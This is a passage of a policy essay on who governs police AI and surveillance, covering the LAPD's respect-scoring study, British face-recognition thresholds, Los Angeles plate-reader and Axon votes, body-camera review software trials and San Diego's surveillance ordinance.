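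| Decision | Who took part | Who decided, or would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data access: who may see the footage | The research team, the city, the Police Commission and the LAPD | The city and the LAPD, through the December 2022 agreement |
| Publication: what everyone else may see | The research team | The team for its findings, labels and model; the city and the LAPD for the footage |
| Purchase or adoption | Police commissioners and LAPD leaders, who heard the first findings | The LAPD, which had announced no decision by December 2025 |
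| Purpose: what the scores are for | Researchers, who have suggested several uses | Any department that adopts the model |
| Threshold: which scores lead to action | Nobody yet | Any department that adopts the model |
| Consequences for officers | Researchers, who have suggested coaching and promotions | Any department that adopts the model |
| Withdrawal: when to stop | Nobody yet | Each department, for its own use |

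Residents and annotators do not appear in any row, although they influenced what the model measures and how it scores a stop.

### Control of the footage

The team gained access to LAPD footage because it had the support of LAPD leaders and a mandate from the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian board that oversees the department. The board's inspector general helped arrange the collaboration. Graham and colleagues say this backing, along with money from non-profit and public funders, let them consult people who would never buy the tool. The mandate gives the research some public authority because the city's elected mayor appoints the commissioners. But permission to study footage is much narrower than permission to score officers with the resulting model.

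The 2022 agreement between the team and the city keeps the recordings from the public. The team has posted anonymised survey answers, annotations, analysis code and its annotation manual online. An outside researcher can therefore recalculate how much the annotators disagreed, but can't watch a stop to see whether they all missed something. If a driver remembers an officer mocking him and the annotators gave that officer a 4, nobody outside the project can check who was right.

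The secrecy protects the drivers in the footage. Graham and colleagues add that a model can find patterns in thousands of recordings without anyone watching them. That reduces the intrusion, though people would still have to watch some footage to check the model's work. A city could let independent reviewers check a sample under the same confidentiality rules that annotators accepted.

Graham and colleagues warn that any veto held by a police partner could extend to how researchers define their measures and instruct annotators. They present this as a general risk and describe no occasion when the LAPD used such a veto. They also call their access unique, so a more critical team might not be able to repeat the study.

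### The first findings

On December 16, 2025, Graham presented the project's first findings to the police commissioners, as the agreement required. The findings came from the annotators' labels, not from a model. Officers and drivers were both less respectful in the 500 stops with a search than in the 500 without one. The table gives the results, as LAist reported them, by the driver's race and wealth as perceived by the annotators.

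| | Stops without a search | Stops with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Officers showed more respect to Black drivers than to Hispanic drivers, with no significant difference between white and non-white drivers | No significant difference |
| Wealth | Officers showed more respect to drivers who looked wealthier | No significant difference |

Annotators also tended to rate a stop as more legitimate when they thought the officer had been more respectful.

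"No significant difference" can mean that officers treated the groups alike, or that there were too few stops to tell. Everyday Respect gave the commissioners the number of stops behind each comparison of officers' respect by race:

| Driver's apparent race | Stops without a search | Stops with a search |
|---|---|---|
| White | 66 | 17 |
| Black | 86 | 174 |
| Hispanic | 218 | 216 |

If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about ±0.1 for the 216 searched Hispanic drivers but ±0.4 for the 17 searched white drivers. Officers could have treated white drivers a third of a point better during searches without the study detecting it. The comparison by wealth is even weaker at the top of the scale, because only nine searched drivers looked wealthy.

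The same numbers suggest a racial difference in who gets searched, which ratings of respect don't capture. Among these three groups, Black drivers made up 23% of the stops without a search and 43% of those with one. White drivers made up 18% and 4%, respectively. The team chose stops at random within each category, so the contrast probably reflects whom LAPD officers search. It doesn't show whether the searches were justified. But if the department judged fairness only by courtesy, it could find little racial difference in how officers behaved during searches and overlook a large one in whom they searched.

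The LAPD's public response was warm but vague. Captain Shannon White, of its Strategic Planning and Policies Division, told the commissioners that the department looked forward to using the research to spark "actionable change within the department". The LAPD did not answer LAist's questions about the findings or whether and how it would use the finished model. It does not appear to have adopted the model since. The part of the 2022 agreement that the team showed the commissioners specifies what researchers must present but does not require the police to act on it.

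### From describing stops to judging officers

In their presentation, the researchers said they wanted to describe patterns across 1,000 stops, not to judge an officer's conduct in any single stop. But Graham told LAist that departments could use a finished model to find the officers who communicate most respectfully and give them promotions or training posts. Graham and colleagues also mention public transparency, real-time monitoring, supervision and coaching as possible uses.

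These uses need different levels of accuracy. When a researcher compares thousands of stops, many of the model's random errors cancel out. An officer up for promotion may have only a few dozen scored stops, so a handful of bad predictions could decide the result. The purpose also affects where a department should set the threshold. Suppose it scores 1,000 stops in a day, and most annotators would call the officer disrespectful in 20 of them. The figures below are invented.

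| | Flag more stops | Flag fewer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespectful stops flagged | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Other stops flagged | 49 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 50% |

If a flag leads to a short conversation with a sergeant, the first setting may be reasonable, even though three out of four flags are wrong. If a flag can block a promotion, officers have a strong case for the second setting. But then half of the drivers whom officers treated disrespectfully get no response, so those drivers have a case against it. Labelling more footage can't settle this disagreement.

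Graham responds to the uncertainty over the LAPD by saying that others can use the model. The team plans to release it for free, with its code and research open to inspection, and other departments have shown interest. Graham said the team might soon work with police in Rochester, New York, on a trial of de-escalation techniques. The researchers have also offered to run further analyses for the LAPD's training division, the inspector general, the mayor's office, the City Council and community organisations.

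Open release would let a small department use the model without paying a vendor and let a critic test it for errors. It would help residents less than it seems to, because a community group could download the model but would have no footage of ordinary stops to run it on. A police department would have both the model and the footage. It could score every stop from the viewpoint of a former officer, and neither the researchers nor the annotators could prevent it.

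As safeguards, Golazizian and colleagues favour human analysis over automated decisions and say they limit their claims about deployment. They suggest that future work could explore "gated release mechanisms and participatory governance with community stakeholders". Under gated release, users must meet conditions before they get the model. For example, a board of residents and officers could license it for coaching, forbid its use in discipline and cancel the licence of a department that broke the rules.

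The drawback is that a department that disliked the conditions could buy a commercial product without any. Even so, a team that starts with gated release can open the model later, but it can't recall copies once people have downloaded them. If the researchers want residents to help govern the model, they need to arrange that before an open release.

### Britain's dispute over a threshold

British police have already had to choose between more leads and fewer false matches. Forces search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for faces that resemble a suspect's. The software scores each resemblance and returns a potential match only if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold produces more leads but also more matches to innocent people.

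The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the system. In December 2025 the Guardian reported the laboratory's results at one setting. The false positive rate is the share of searches that return a match even though the person in the photograph is not in the database.

| Person in the photograph | False positive rate | Wrongful results per 10,000 such searches |
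|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so a review that compared only racial groups would have missed most of the problem.

The Guardian, working with the newsroom Liberty Investigates, then reported that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

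That is a serious loss for investigators. In 1,000 searches, 420 fewer would return a potential match, and some of those might have identified a violent offender. But the figure includes incorrect matches, so to judge the trade-off, the chiefs would also need to know how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person rather than someone innocent. The Home Office said that trained staff check the results by eye, which should catch some mistakes. However, the software selects people who look alike, so the mistakes can be hard to spot.

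Forces that wanted more leads got the setting changed, and the people most likely to appear as false matches apparently had no say. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces in England and Wales, said that nobody had told the affected communities about the failures. Abimbola Johnson, who chaired an independent board scrutinising the police's plan on race, said its meetings had hardly discussed the spread of face recognition. The police chiefs chose the lower threshold without asking Black women, and a panel of them might have accepted it for murder cases but rejected it for shoplifting.

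The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and planned to trial it in early 2026. A better algorithm would make the choice easier, since police could have more leads for the same number of errors, but somebody would still have to set its threshold.

### Los Angeles and the licence-plate readers

While the LAPD's plans for the respect model remained unclear, the department pursued two agreements with Axon, the company behind Draft One: a three-month trial of licence-plate readers on street lights and a ten-year contract for cameras and Tasers. Elected officials had a formal role in both decisions, but they have not had one in any decision about using the respect model.

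The trial involves 30 cameras in the west San Fernando Valley and costs the city nothing, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). A free trial appeals to a city with a tight budget, but it also removes one of the usual occasions for scrutiny, because nobody has to ask the Council for money. The Police Commission approved the trial in September 2026. Two months earlier, the commission's inspector general had sent it *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026), which examined how well the department's existing readers worked during August and September 2025.

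In many cities the Commission's approval might have been final, although some have surveillance ordinances that require a vote by elected officials first. In Los Angeles, the city charter lets the Council review a decision by a board of commissioners only if two-thirds of the Council, or ten of its 15 members, agree. The Council then has 21 days to veto the decision, which also takes ten votes. A veto sends the matter back to the board, and the Council can't rewrite the decision itself.

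MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that the Council voted 10 to 4 on October 6 to take up the trial. Two weeks later, a committee recommended a veto. On October 27, the last of the 21 days, nine members voted to veto the trial and send it back, and six voted against. The veto failed by one vote, so the trial went ahead. Council President Marqueece Harris-Dawson had co-sponsored the motion to take up the trial but voted against the veto.

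The two-thirds rule protects whatever the Commission decides from a narrow political majority, so it does not necessarily favour the police. It would presumably have protected a decision to refuse the cameras as well. Once the commissioners had approved the cameras, opponents needed ten votes to overturn the decision and supporters needed only six to keep it.

Even a successful veto would not have banned the cameras. Hugo Soto-Martinez, the councilman who led the effort, wanted the commissioners to add safeguards before the trial began. John Lee, who supported the trial, asked them to audit it afterwards. MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026) describes both sets of requests:

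| | Soto-Martinez | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the trial | After the trial, before any expansion |
| Audit | An independent audit of how the LAPD and outside agencies had used plate data in the past | An audit of the trial's privacy, security, data retention, access and compliance |
| Sharing data | The Commission to oversee sharing with outside bodies | The audit to identify everyone with direct or indirect access |
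| Further limits | Fewer LAPD staff with access | The Commission to confirm that safeguards are in place |

Lee's approach would let auditors examine the actual system, and limiting the trial to three months and 30 cameras would limit the harm in the meantime. But if another agency copies a record of where someone's car was, neither the audit nor taking the camera down will delete that copy. By the end of the trial, the department may also have begun to rely on the tool, which can make refusing an expansion harder than refusing the trial would have been.

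The members also disagreed about what the cameras reveal. Traci Park, who supported the trial, argued that the system does not use face recognition, record sound or identify drivers, and has no data field for race or immigration status. Eunisses Hernandez replied that it would expand surveillance that could put immigrant families at risk. Both points can be true, because an agency with access to vehicle registrations can look up a plate's owner even if the plate reader does not store the driver's name. The risk depends mostly on who can search the data, which was the subject of two of Soto-Martinez's three requests.

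Bob Blumenfield, who represents the district that will get the cameras, voted against the veto. In Pitkin's terms, he is an authorised representative of its residents, who can vote him out if they dislike the result. He has a stronger claim to speak for them than any annotator in the Los Angeles project. But the cameras will also photograph people who drive through the district and can't vote there. The full Council represents more of them, and most of its members wanted to send the trial back.

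### The ten-year contract

Under the larger agreement, the city would pay Axon up to $258.7 million for body cameras, Tasers and in-car video, or an average of up to about $26 million a year. Everyday Respect paid its annotators roughly $600,000, which equals less than nine days of spending at that maximum rate.

According to CityHallPass, an independent guide to the city's government, the contract was on the agenda of the Council's Budget and Finance Committee for November 17, and the Council has until January 12, 2027 to act (*LA City Council Budget and Finance Committee agenda, Nov 17, 2026*, 2026). The Council had not voted when the guide appeared in mid-November.

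The deadline may matter as much as the vote. When the LAPD proposed an earlier Axon contract, for in-car video, the mayor's office told the Council it had 60 days to act or the contract would count as approved. The notice accompanies the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer's *Proposed agreement with Axon Enterprise, Inc., and the Los Angeles Police Department* (2022). If the same rule applies to the new contract, as its deadline suggests, Axon could win ten years of business without a vote by the full Council. To stop it, opponents would have to get the contract onto the agenda and defeat it before the deadline.

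A time limit stops a council from blocking a contract by ignoring it, which is sensible because the police need working cameras. But ten years is longer than two four-year Council terms. Unless the contract lets the city leave cheaply, members elected in 2030 may find that their predecessors have already decided whether to withdraw.

The contract could also shape later choices about AI. A department that already uses Axon's cameras and storage can add Draft One more easily than a rival's product. A free model from a university would also be harder to add if it could not connect to the department's footage storage. The Council could reduce this problem with contract terms that let the city export its recordings to other software and require separate approval for any new AI feature. It has the most leverage to ask for these terms before the city signs.

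## How officers and other frontline staff shape police AI

Officers, analysts and judges decide from case to case what to do with the software a city council pays for. Developers have good reasons to consult them. Frontline staff know much about the work that never enters the records, and they have experience of judging danger on the street. In Los Angeles, interviews with officers helped Graham and colleagues work out which driver behaviour and circumstances make officers feel threatened. Staff may also refuse to use a tool they dislike, whether or not anyone consulted them.

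### Judges who ignored a risk score

A 2010 Pennsylvania law required the state's Sentencing Commission to develop a risk score for judges. Courts began using the score in July 2020. It estimates whether a person will be reconvicted within three years of leaving prison, and ranges from 0 to 18 points based on characteristics such as age and earlier convictions. For age, a person under 21 gets five points and a person over 49 gets none. If the total is low or high, the judge should consider ordering a pre-sentence report, which might lead the judge to choose an alternative sentence.

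For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and Commission staff. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and some called it "useless" or "a non-thing". Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk scores than their colleagues. But the Commission's own analysis also found the tool had no effect on sentencing.

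Pruss attributes this to county habits about ordering reports, poor communication with judges, and changes the Commission made in response to critics. Distrust of algorithms doesn't explain it, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment criticised this version. Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies, overwhelmingly negative. It switched from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction, and removed the most controversial features one at a time. In the final version, a judge sees a small box reading "Additional Information" if the person is either low-risk or high-risk, with no indication of which, and "NA" otherwise.

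Members of the public could therefore weaken the tool but not stop it, while judges made it irrelevant by ignoring it, without having to persuade anyone. Probation officers had less success. They warned that more reports would burden departments that were already overwhelmed, but the Commission adopted the tool without securing extra resources for them. Although judges ignored the tool, Pruss suggests that it may have created hidden work for probation staff and kept some defendants in detention longer before their cases ended.

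### What happens when staff override the software

Most judges who have a risk score neither ignore it completely nor always follow it, and the effect on fairness depends on when they depart from it. Pruss describes several studies with different results:

| Tool | What staff did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk score in Kentucky | Judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants | Racial disparities in release grew |
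| Sentencing risk score in Virginia | Judges often departed from the recommendations | Young people avoided longer sentences, but Black defendants received harsher sentences than others with the same score |
| Child-neglect score in Pennsylvania | Call screeners considered each family's wider circumstances and allowed for the tool's limitations | The gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation shrank |

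RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges who usually followed one tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did. Judges who departed from the recommendations often put more weight on criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Some of the gap may exist because lenient judges agree with lenient recommendations, but the result is a reason not to assume that human discretion makes outcomes more lenient. A developer who tested only the software would have missed these effects.

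Judges can also use a risk score to protect themselves. Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. For example, a judge who expects criticism for releasing someone might cite a low score, but leave the score out of the explanation when it does not support the decision.

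### Officers who doubt the forecast

For *The 'uberization of policing'* (2020), Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four large British police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including patrol officers, analysts and people who developed prediction software. One chief inspector imagined officers receiving patrol instructions on their phones, as Uber drivers receive ride requests. But several officers who had used prediction software said it predicted the obvious, such as shoplifting in shopping centres. One domestic violence specialist felt disrespected by the idea that a machine could replace his expertise.

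Many also explained that police records reflect officers' choices, such as letting someone off with a warning or choosing one label for an incident over another, and that the software learns from those choices. That gives them good reason to be sceptical when a forecast matches what they already believed. The forecast and the belief may both come from the same past patrols, so the match doesn't confirm that either is right.

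Senior staff helped recruit the interviewees, who were all white, and only a few officers expressed reluctance to use the predictions. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what officers think than of how often they ignore the predictions. The chief inspector and a developer did expect resistance, and proposed to overcome it by turning patrols into a game. An officer would earn a point for reaching a hotspot and another for completing a task there, such as visiting a shop with a history of robberies. Managers could publish the scores and praise the top scorers. This might get officers to the hotspots, but it would discourage them from ignoring a forecast they had good reason to think was wrong.

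Officers can resist more quietly by manipulating data. The sociologist Sarah Brayne did an ethnography of LAPD officers who used PredPol, observing them closely at work. Angèle Christin did the same with prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial risk score. As Pruss recounts, both groups felt that managers could use the technology to monitor their performance and limit their discretion. They responded by dragging their feet and manipulating data to make the system useless.

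This may protect officers from their managers, but it can harm residents. Suppose a department asks officers to log each visit to a predicted hotspot, and some log visits they never made. An analyst would see crime continuing despite apparently heavy patrols, and might recommend sending more officers.

### Police unions and body-camera review

Officers have more formal power when a tool measures their own conduct, because their unions can object that it changes their working conditions. The Chicago company Truleo sells software that transcribes body-camera audio, rates how professional the officer was and flags recordings for supervisors. According to ProPublica, supervisors can choose what it flags, such as swearing, interrupting civilians or muting the camera.

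Seattle's police began using Truleo in 2021. Carter reports in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny* that they renewed the contract on January 15, 2023, for two years at a cost of $400,000. The department paid from a discretionary fund because the City Council had refused to finance the programme. Press reports about the software surprised the officers' union. Its president, Mike Solan, told Axios that the department should have negotiated the change with the union (*Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers*, 2023).

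The department cancelled the contract on February 7, 23 days after renewing it. Solan said this happened the day he complained to the police chief, according to Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023). The department cited labour concerns and the Council's apparent lack of interest. The ACLU of Washington had also objected, but over the privacy of the people officers recorded.

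The timing of the cancellation drew suspicion later that year. On January 23, a body camera had recorded the union's vice president laughing during a call with Solan about a woman another officer had struck and killed with a police car. The vice president said he had been mocking the way lawyers would argue over her death. Open Vallejo noted that Truleo marked recordings as a risk if they contained certain words, including "dead", which the vice president had used. Even the ACLU of Washington found the cancellation troubling in light of his remarks. The timing doesn't prove that the union was trying to hide the recording, and a police employee eventually found it without Truleo.

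In January 2022, the police union in Vallejo, California, sent the chief a grievance and a demand to stop, objecting to the "unilateral implementation" of Truleo. The chief offered to meet union representatives, but opposition continued. After he resigned, his former deputy took over and cancelled the contract about a month later. According to messages obtained by Open Vallejo, a Truleo employee said the new chief cancelled it because the software had begun to reveal unprofessional behaviour, though the company had an obvious interest in that explanation. Stronger evidence of the union's motives is its earlier attempt to stop the city from installing an interim police auditor, also because the city had not properly consulted it. Its objection to Truleo was therefore part of a wider resistance to outside scrutiny, or at least to scrutiny it had not negotiated.

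Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, said in 2023 that Seattle and Vallejo were the only agencies to have cancelled, and that neither had met with its union first. Los Angeles took more care with Everyday Respect. Michel Moore, then the police chief, told Wexler (2023) in *How LAPD is using artificial intelligence to study policing* that the project worried rank-and-file officers when the city announced it. Moore credited the leadership of the officers' union and said the researchers would not learn officers' identities. Everyone involved would also have to sign a confidentiality agreement and pass a background check.

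These conditions probably made the study possible, and they are fair to officers whose recordings the city handed over for research. But a background check could discourage people with arrest records from applying to rate the footage, even if the project wanted to hire people with that experience.

Unions bargain over jobs and money as well as scrutiny. In San Diego, the police chief says AI could speed up report writing, while the union wants the city to fund staffing first (Aarons, 2026, *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training*). In New York state, a union has sued on behalf of Onondaga County's emergency dispatchers over software that answers some non-emergency calls. It argues that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI (Police1, 2026, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls*). The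 union could win or lose on those grounds regardless of how well the software serves callers.

### Does automated review improve officers' behaviour?

When a union stops such a tool, residents lose something only if the tool works. Researchers have tested Truleo in randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign officers to automated review or to a comparison group. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports trials in two large agencies, which NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) identifies as Aurora, Colorado, and Richland County, South Carolina. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* (White, Watts and Malm, 2026) reports a six-month trial in two smaller Arizona departments with just under 100 officers in total.

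| Agency | Professionalism | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Swearing, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months | None reported |
| Richland County | Highly professional behaviour nearly doubled among deputies under review | None reported |
| Apache Junction and Casa Grande, Arizona | Officers under review received more high ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant | Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction; the combined results were less certain |

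The Aurora figure comes from The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. It is a fall among officers, not the gap between those under review and the comparison group, so it may overstate or understate the software's effect. Aurora was under a consent decree, a court-backed agreement to reform, while Richland County had no such outside oversight. Adams and colleagues plausibly conclude that the institutional setting shapes the effect, but the two agencies differ in many ways, so the trials can't show that the decree caused the different results.

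The fall in force in Apache Junction would matter most to residents, but it could be due to chance. White and colleagues compared at least six outcomes, including complaints, stops and arrests. If a tool had no effect on six independent outcomes, it would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95⁶). The evidence for the combined force result weakened when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The trial was also small, so it could have missed a real improvement in professionalism.

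A more basic problem is that the professionalism ratings came from the software being tested. Truleo emails officers praise after a highly professional encounter, and White said in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras* that officers knew very well what to say to get one of these emails. Arnold Ventures paid for the Arizona research and has supported Truleo. In the other trials, some officers admitted tailoring their behavior to the software's rules. One rule gives credit for explanations of more than 25 words, according to NHPR.

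Adams asked whether it matters if an officer explains a stop only to earn a better score. It may not matter to the driver, because a clear explanation is useful whatever the officer's motive, and both sides benefit if the habit makes stops less likely to escalate. But a long, condescending explanation could also pass a 25-word test. To distinguish it from a clear one, researchers would need ratings from drivers or from people watching the footage, as well as outcomes the software doesn't score.

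### What residents can't refuse

People stopped by police have none of the ordinary ways of resisting police AI that officers have. A driver can't ignore the professionalism score that determines whether a supervisor watches a stop, or choose what the officer writes in the record. No law requires the police to bargain with drivers over changes to how stops are conducted. Residents can complain, sue or vote, but these routes are slow and uncertain. The ACLU of Colorado opposed Aurora's contract over privacy and surveillance concerns, but the City Council approved it anyway, according to Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video*.

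The software can also rate the public. The plan for the Arizona trial, described in Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology*, included Truleo's measures of community members' gratitude, risk and noncompliance. Officers in the trial knew about the software and could learn how to improve their ratings, but a frightened driver who didn't thank an officer would have had little chance to learn that the software measured gratitude.

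Police unions also have a stronger mandate than most participants in AI projects. Their leaders usually answer to members who can vote them out, so these leaders are representatives in Pitkin's sense, unlike an annotator with an arrest record. But a good union leader will put officers' interests first when they conflict with drivers' interests.

### A check on bad tools or a shield from scrutiny

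Departments may have good reason to welcome frontline resistance, because staff see mistakes that developers miss and can stop a wrong prediction from leading to a wrongful search or a longer sentence. Similarly, the child-neglect screeners reduced a racial gap that the score alone would have produced. Departments that punished every departure from the software would lose this protection.

A less flattering explanation is that staff resist because they want to keep unchecked power. This fits Kentucky, where judges' use of discretion widened racial disparities, and gains some support from Vallejo, where the union fought both the software and the auditor. Solan's position is harder to classify. He told NPR that he did not oppose Truleo itself but wanted its use negotiated in the union contract. Negotiation could produce reasonable safeguards or a tool that has no consequences for officers.

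Officers have legitimate interests when a tool measures them. An officer who swears while pulling someone out of the path of a lorry could trigger the same flag as one who swears at a driver. Consulting officers about such cases makes the scores more accurate, and an officer who can challenge a mistake has less reason to sabotage the system. It also seems fair to tell employees that software is rating them.

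Letting officers decide which conduct counts and what happens afterwards puts fairness at risk. Requiring a person to watch the footage before disciplining anyone protects officers from errors and still lets supervisors find misconduct, but a rule that supervisors may see only praise would hide misconduct from them. Both rules could emerge from the same negotiation, and the department might accept the second to avoid a labour dispute, since neither negotiating party would be harmed by a disrespectful stop.

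Residents therefore need some influence over the terms, even if the union negotiates those that concern employment. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing, democratic authorisation before deployment and continuing public input. The department would then have to justify any agreement with its officers to the people they stop, and the union would have to explain publicly which safeguards it wanted and why.

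## Local laws that require public review of police technology

Some US cities have surveillance ordinances, which require police to explain a surveillance tool to residents and win a vote of elected officials before using it. San Diego adopted its Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance in 2022. In November 2026 the City Council used its yearly review under the ordinance to shut down the police department's 500 streetlight cameras and the licence-plate readers attached to them. A citizen board had advised the Council to reject both more than three years earlier.

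### From impact report to annual review

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) describes the process for a new tool:

1. The department holds at least one public meeting in each council district where it plans to use the tool.
2. It writes an impact report, which covers the tool's purpose, cost, risks and alternatives, and a use policy, which states who may use the tool, for what, and how long the city keeps the data.
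3. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, reviews both documents. It can recommend the tool, recommend it with changes to the policy, object, or make no recommendation. If it does nothing for 90 days, the department can go to the Council anyway.
4. The Council votes. It should approve the tool only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the city will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
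5. The department reports each year on how it used the tool, who received the data, what residents complained about and whether the tool worked. The board advises again, and the Council decides whether to continue.

Both sets of reports cover fairness. Before approval, the department must consider whether the tool could disproportionately affect marginalised communities, and afterwards it must report whether the tool did. But the department that wants the tool also writes the reports, so their value depends largely on whether anyone else has the time and information to check them.

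Other cities divide the work differently. The table describes five laws, with the year each city passed its own.

| City | What the law covers | Who reviews a proposal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2017 | City departments | A community working group, whose members the mayor and City Council appoint | City Council |
| Oakland, 2018 | City departments | A commission of nine residents, whom the mayor and council members choose | City Council |
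| San Francisco, 2019 | City departments | A committee made up mostly of city officials | Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature |
| New York, 2020 | Police only | Members of the public, who can send comments | The police department |
| San Diego, 2022 | City departments, with exemptions | A board of volunteers, whose appointments go through the City Council | City Council |

None of the reviewing bodies can block a tool, but elected officials can in four of the cities. New York's law requires the police to publish their policies and consider comments, but lets the police make the decision. A seat on one of these boards counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder.

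The cities also enforce their laws differently. New York relies on audits by an inspector general, while Oakland, San Francisco and San Diego let residents sue. San Diego's City Council capped legal fees for these suits at $15,000, according to the San Diego Reader. At $500 an hour, that pays for 30 hours of a lawyer's time, which is not much for a case against a city.

### Streetlights that turned out to be cameras

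San Diego's law began with streetlight cameras that hardly anyone knew about. According to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the immigrant-rights group PANA reposted, the city agreed a decade earlier to spend $30 million on "smart" streetlights. The Sustainability Department had proposed them to collect traffic and parking data. The police took well over a year to realise that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras.

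Police began using the footage in 2018 to investigate crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man, so it sometimes helped people hold law enforcement to account. But no resident had agreed to be filmed by the police, and no elected official had voted on that use. Civil rights groups, privacy advocates and technology experts formed the TRUST SD Coalition to oppose it. In September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras turned off.

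Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California San Diego and a member of the coalition, told Gizmodo that the coalition then studied the ordinances in Seattle and Oakland to devise one for San Diego. The Council first approved the plan in December 2020, but final approval took until 2022. After a late request from the police, the Council voted 5 to 4 to amend the draft. The changes included the cap on legal fees and an exemption for city staff who work on federal task forces.

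Residents had more influence here than at any stage of Everyday Respect. They chose the problem, proposed the remedy and campaigned until officials adopted most of it. They were also organised volunteers with unusual expertise, and nobody had elected them either.

### The board's advice in 2023

The first big test was a police proposal for 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers. The board sent the department 111 questions. *San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set* (Hofer, 2023) describes a chaotic June meeting where the replies visibly frustrated board members. The department argued that the law prevented it from releasing some documents and that it did not have to answer every question.

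The San Diego Police Department's *Department Response to Privacy Advisory Board Questions* (2023) named Ubicquia as the proposed camera supplier. It said Ubicquia might hire other companies for services such as plate reading, and that the city would name them when the contracting process allowed. The board therefore had to assess the privacy of a plate-reader network without knowing who would run it. The company was Flock Safety, whose national data-sharing network became the main target of the protests in 2026.

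That June the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the police department's proposal to acquire smart streetlights. *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024) lists a lack of transparency, missing information about vendors and weak safeguards against unauthorised access among the board's concerns. In a draft of the recommendation, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the board accepted that the police were short-staffed and needed to prevent and investigate crime, but objected that they had not supplied critical information that the ordinance required.

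In August the Council approved the streetlight cameras 7 to 2, according to the public broadcaster KPBS, and the plate readers 6 to 3, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). Marni von Wilpert, who chaired the Council's Public Safety Committee, said in a City of San Diego (2023) press release that cameras in busy public places can help prevent and solve crimes.

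Elected council members are entitled to overrule an unelected board on how much privacy to give up for safety, because voters can remove them if they choose badly. But the board objected mainly that the police had left out information. Weighing the evidence differently couldn't fix that, and by approving the cameras anyway, the Council showed departments that they could leave questions unanswered and still get the technology they asked for.

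The board kept trying to influence the details. In November 2023 it unanimously advised on the vendor contract, warning among other things that the terms did not prohibit vendors from sharing data. The following year, a configuration error briefly let other California police agencies search San Diego's plate records. The board had been right to worry about access, although better contract terms might not have prevented this error.

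### Exemptions, empty seats and emergencies

The Council also narrowed the law. More than 300 technologies would have needed review by September 2023, according to StateScoop, so in July 2023 the Council moved the deadline to September 2026 and tightened the definition of surveillance technology. In January 2024 it voted 6 to 2 for further changes. Axios (2024) reported that the majority argued the ordinance wasted time on uncontroversial systems, such as key cards for city buildings. That complaint was reasonable, because reviewing such systems leaves the board less time for face recognition.

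But in addition to key cards, the new exemptions covered security cameras at public facilities and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also search, according to Courthouse News.

Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports that in December 2025 San Diego acquired Flock Nova, software that combines police data from sources such as plate readers and emergency calls. City staff decided the software was exempt because it analysed data from tools the Council had already approved. They did not tell the privacy board, the Council or the public, who learned of the contract from Axios the following spring.

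The police said they were not using Flock Nova and did not plan to put plate data into it. The people who wanted the tool had decided whether anyone else would review it. Tim Blood, the board's chair, did not dispute the exemption but wanted board members to join the discussion in close cases. Councilmember Henry Foster III called the exemption inappropriate and said the police had planned it.

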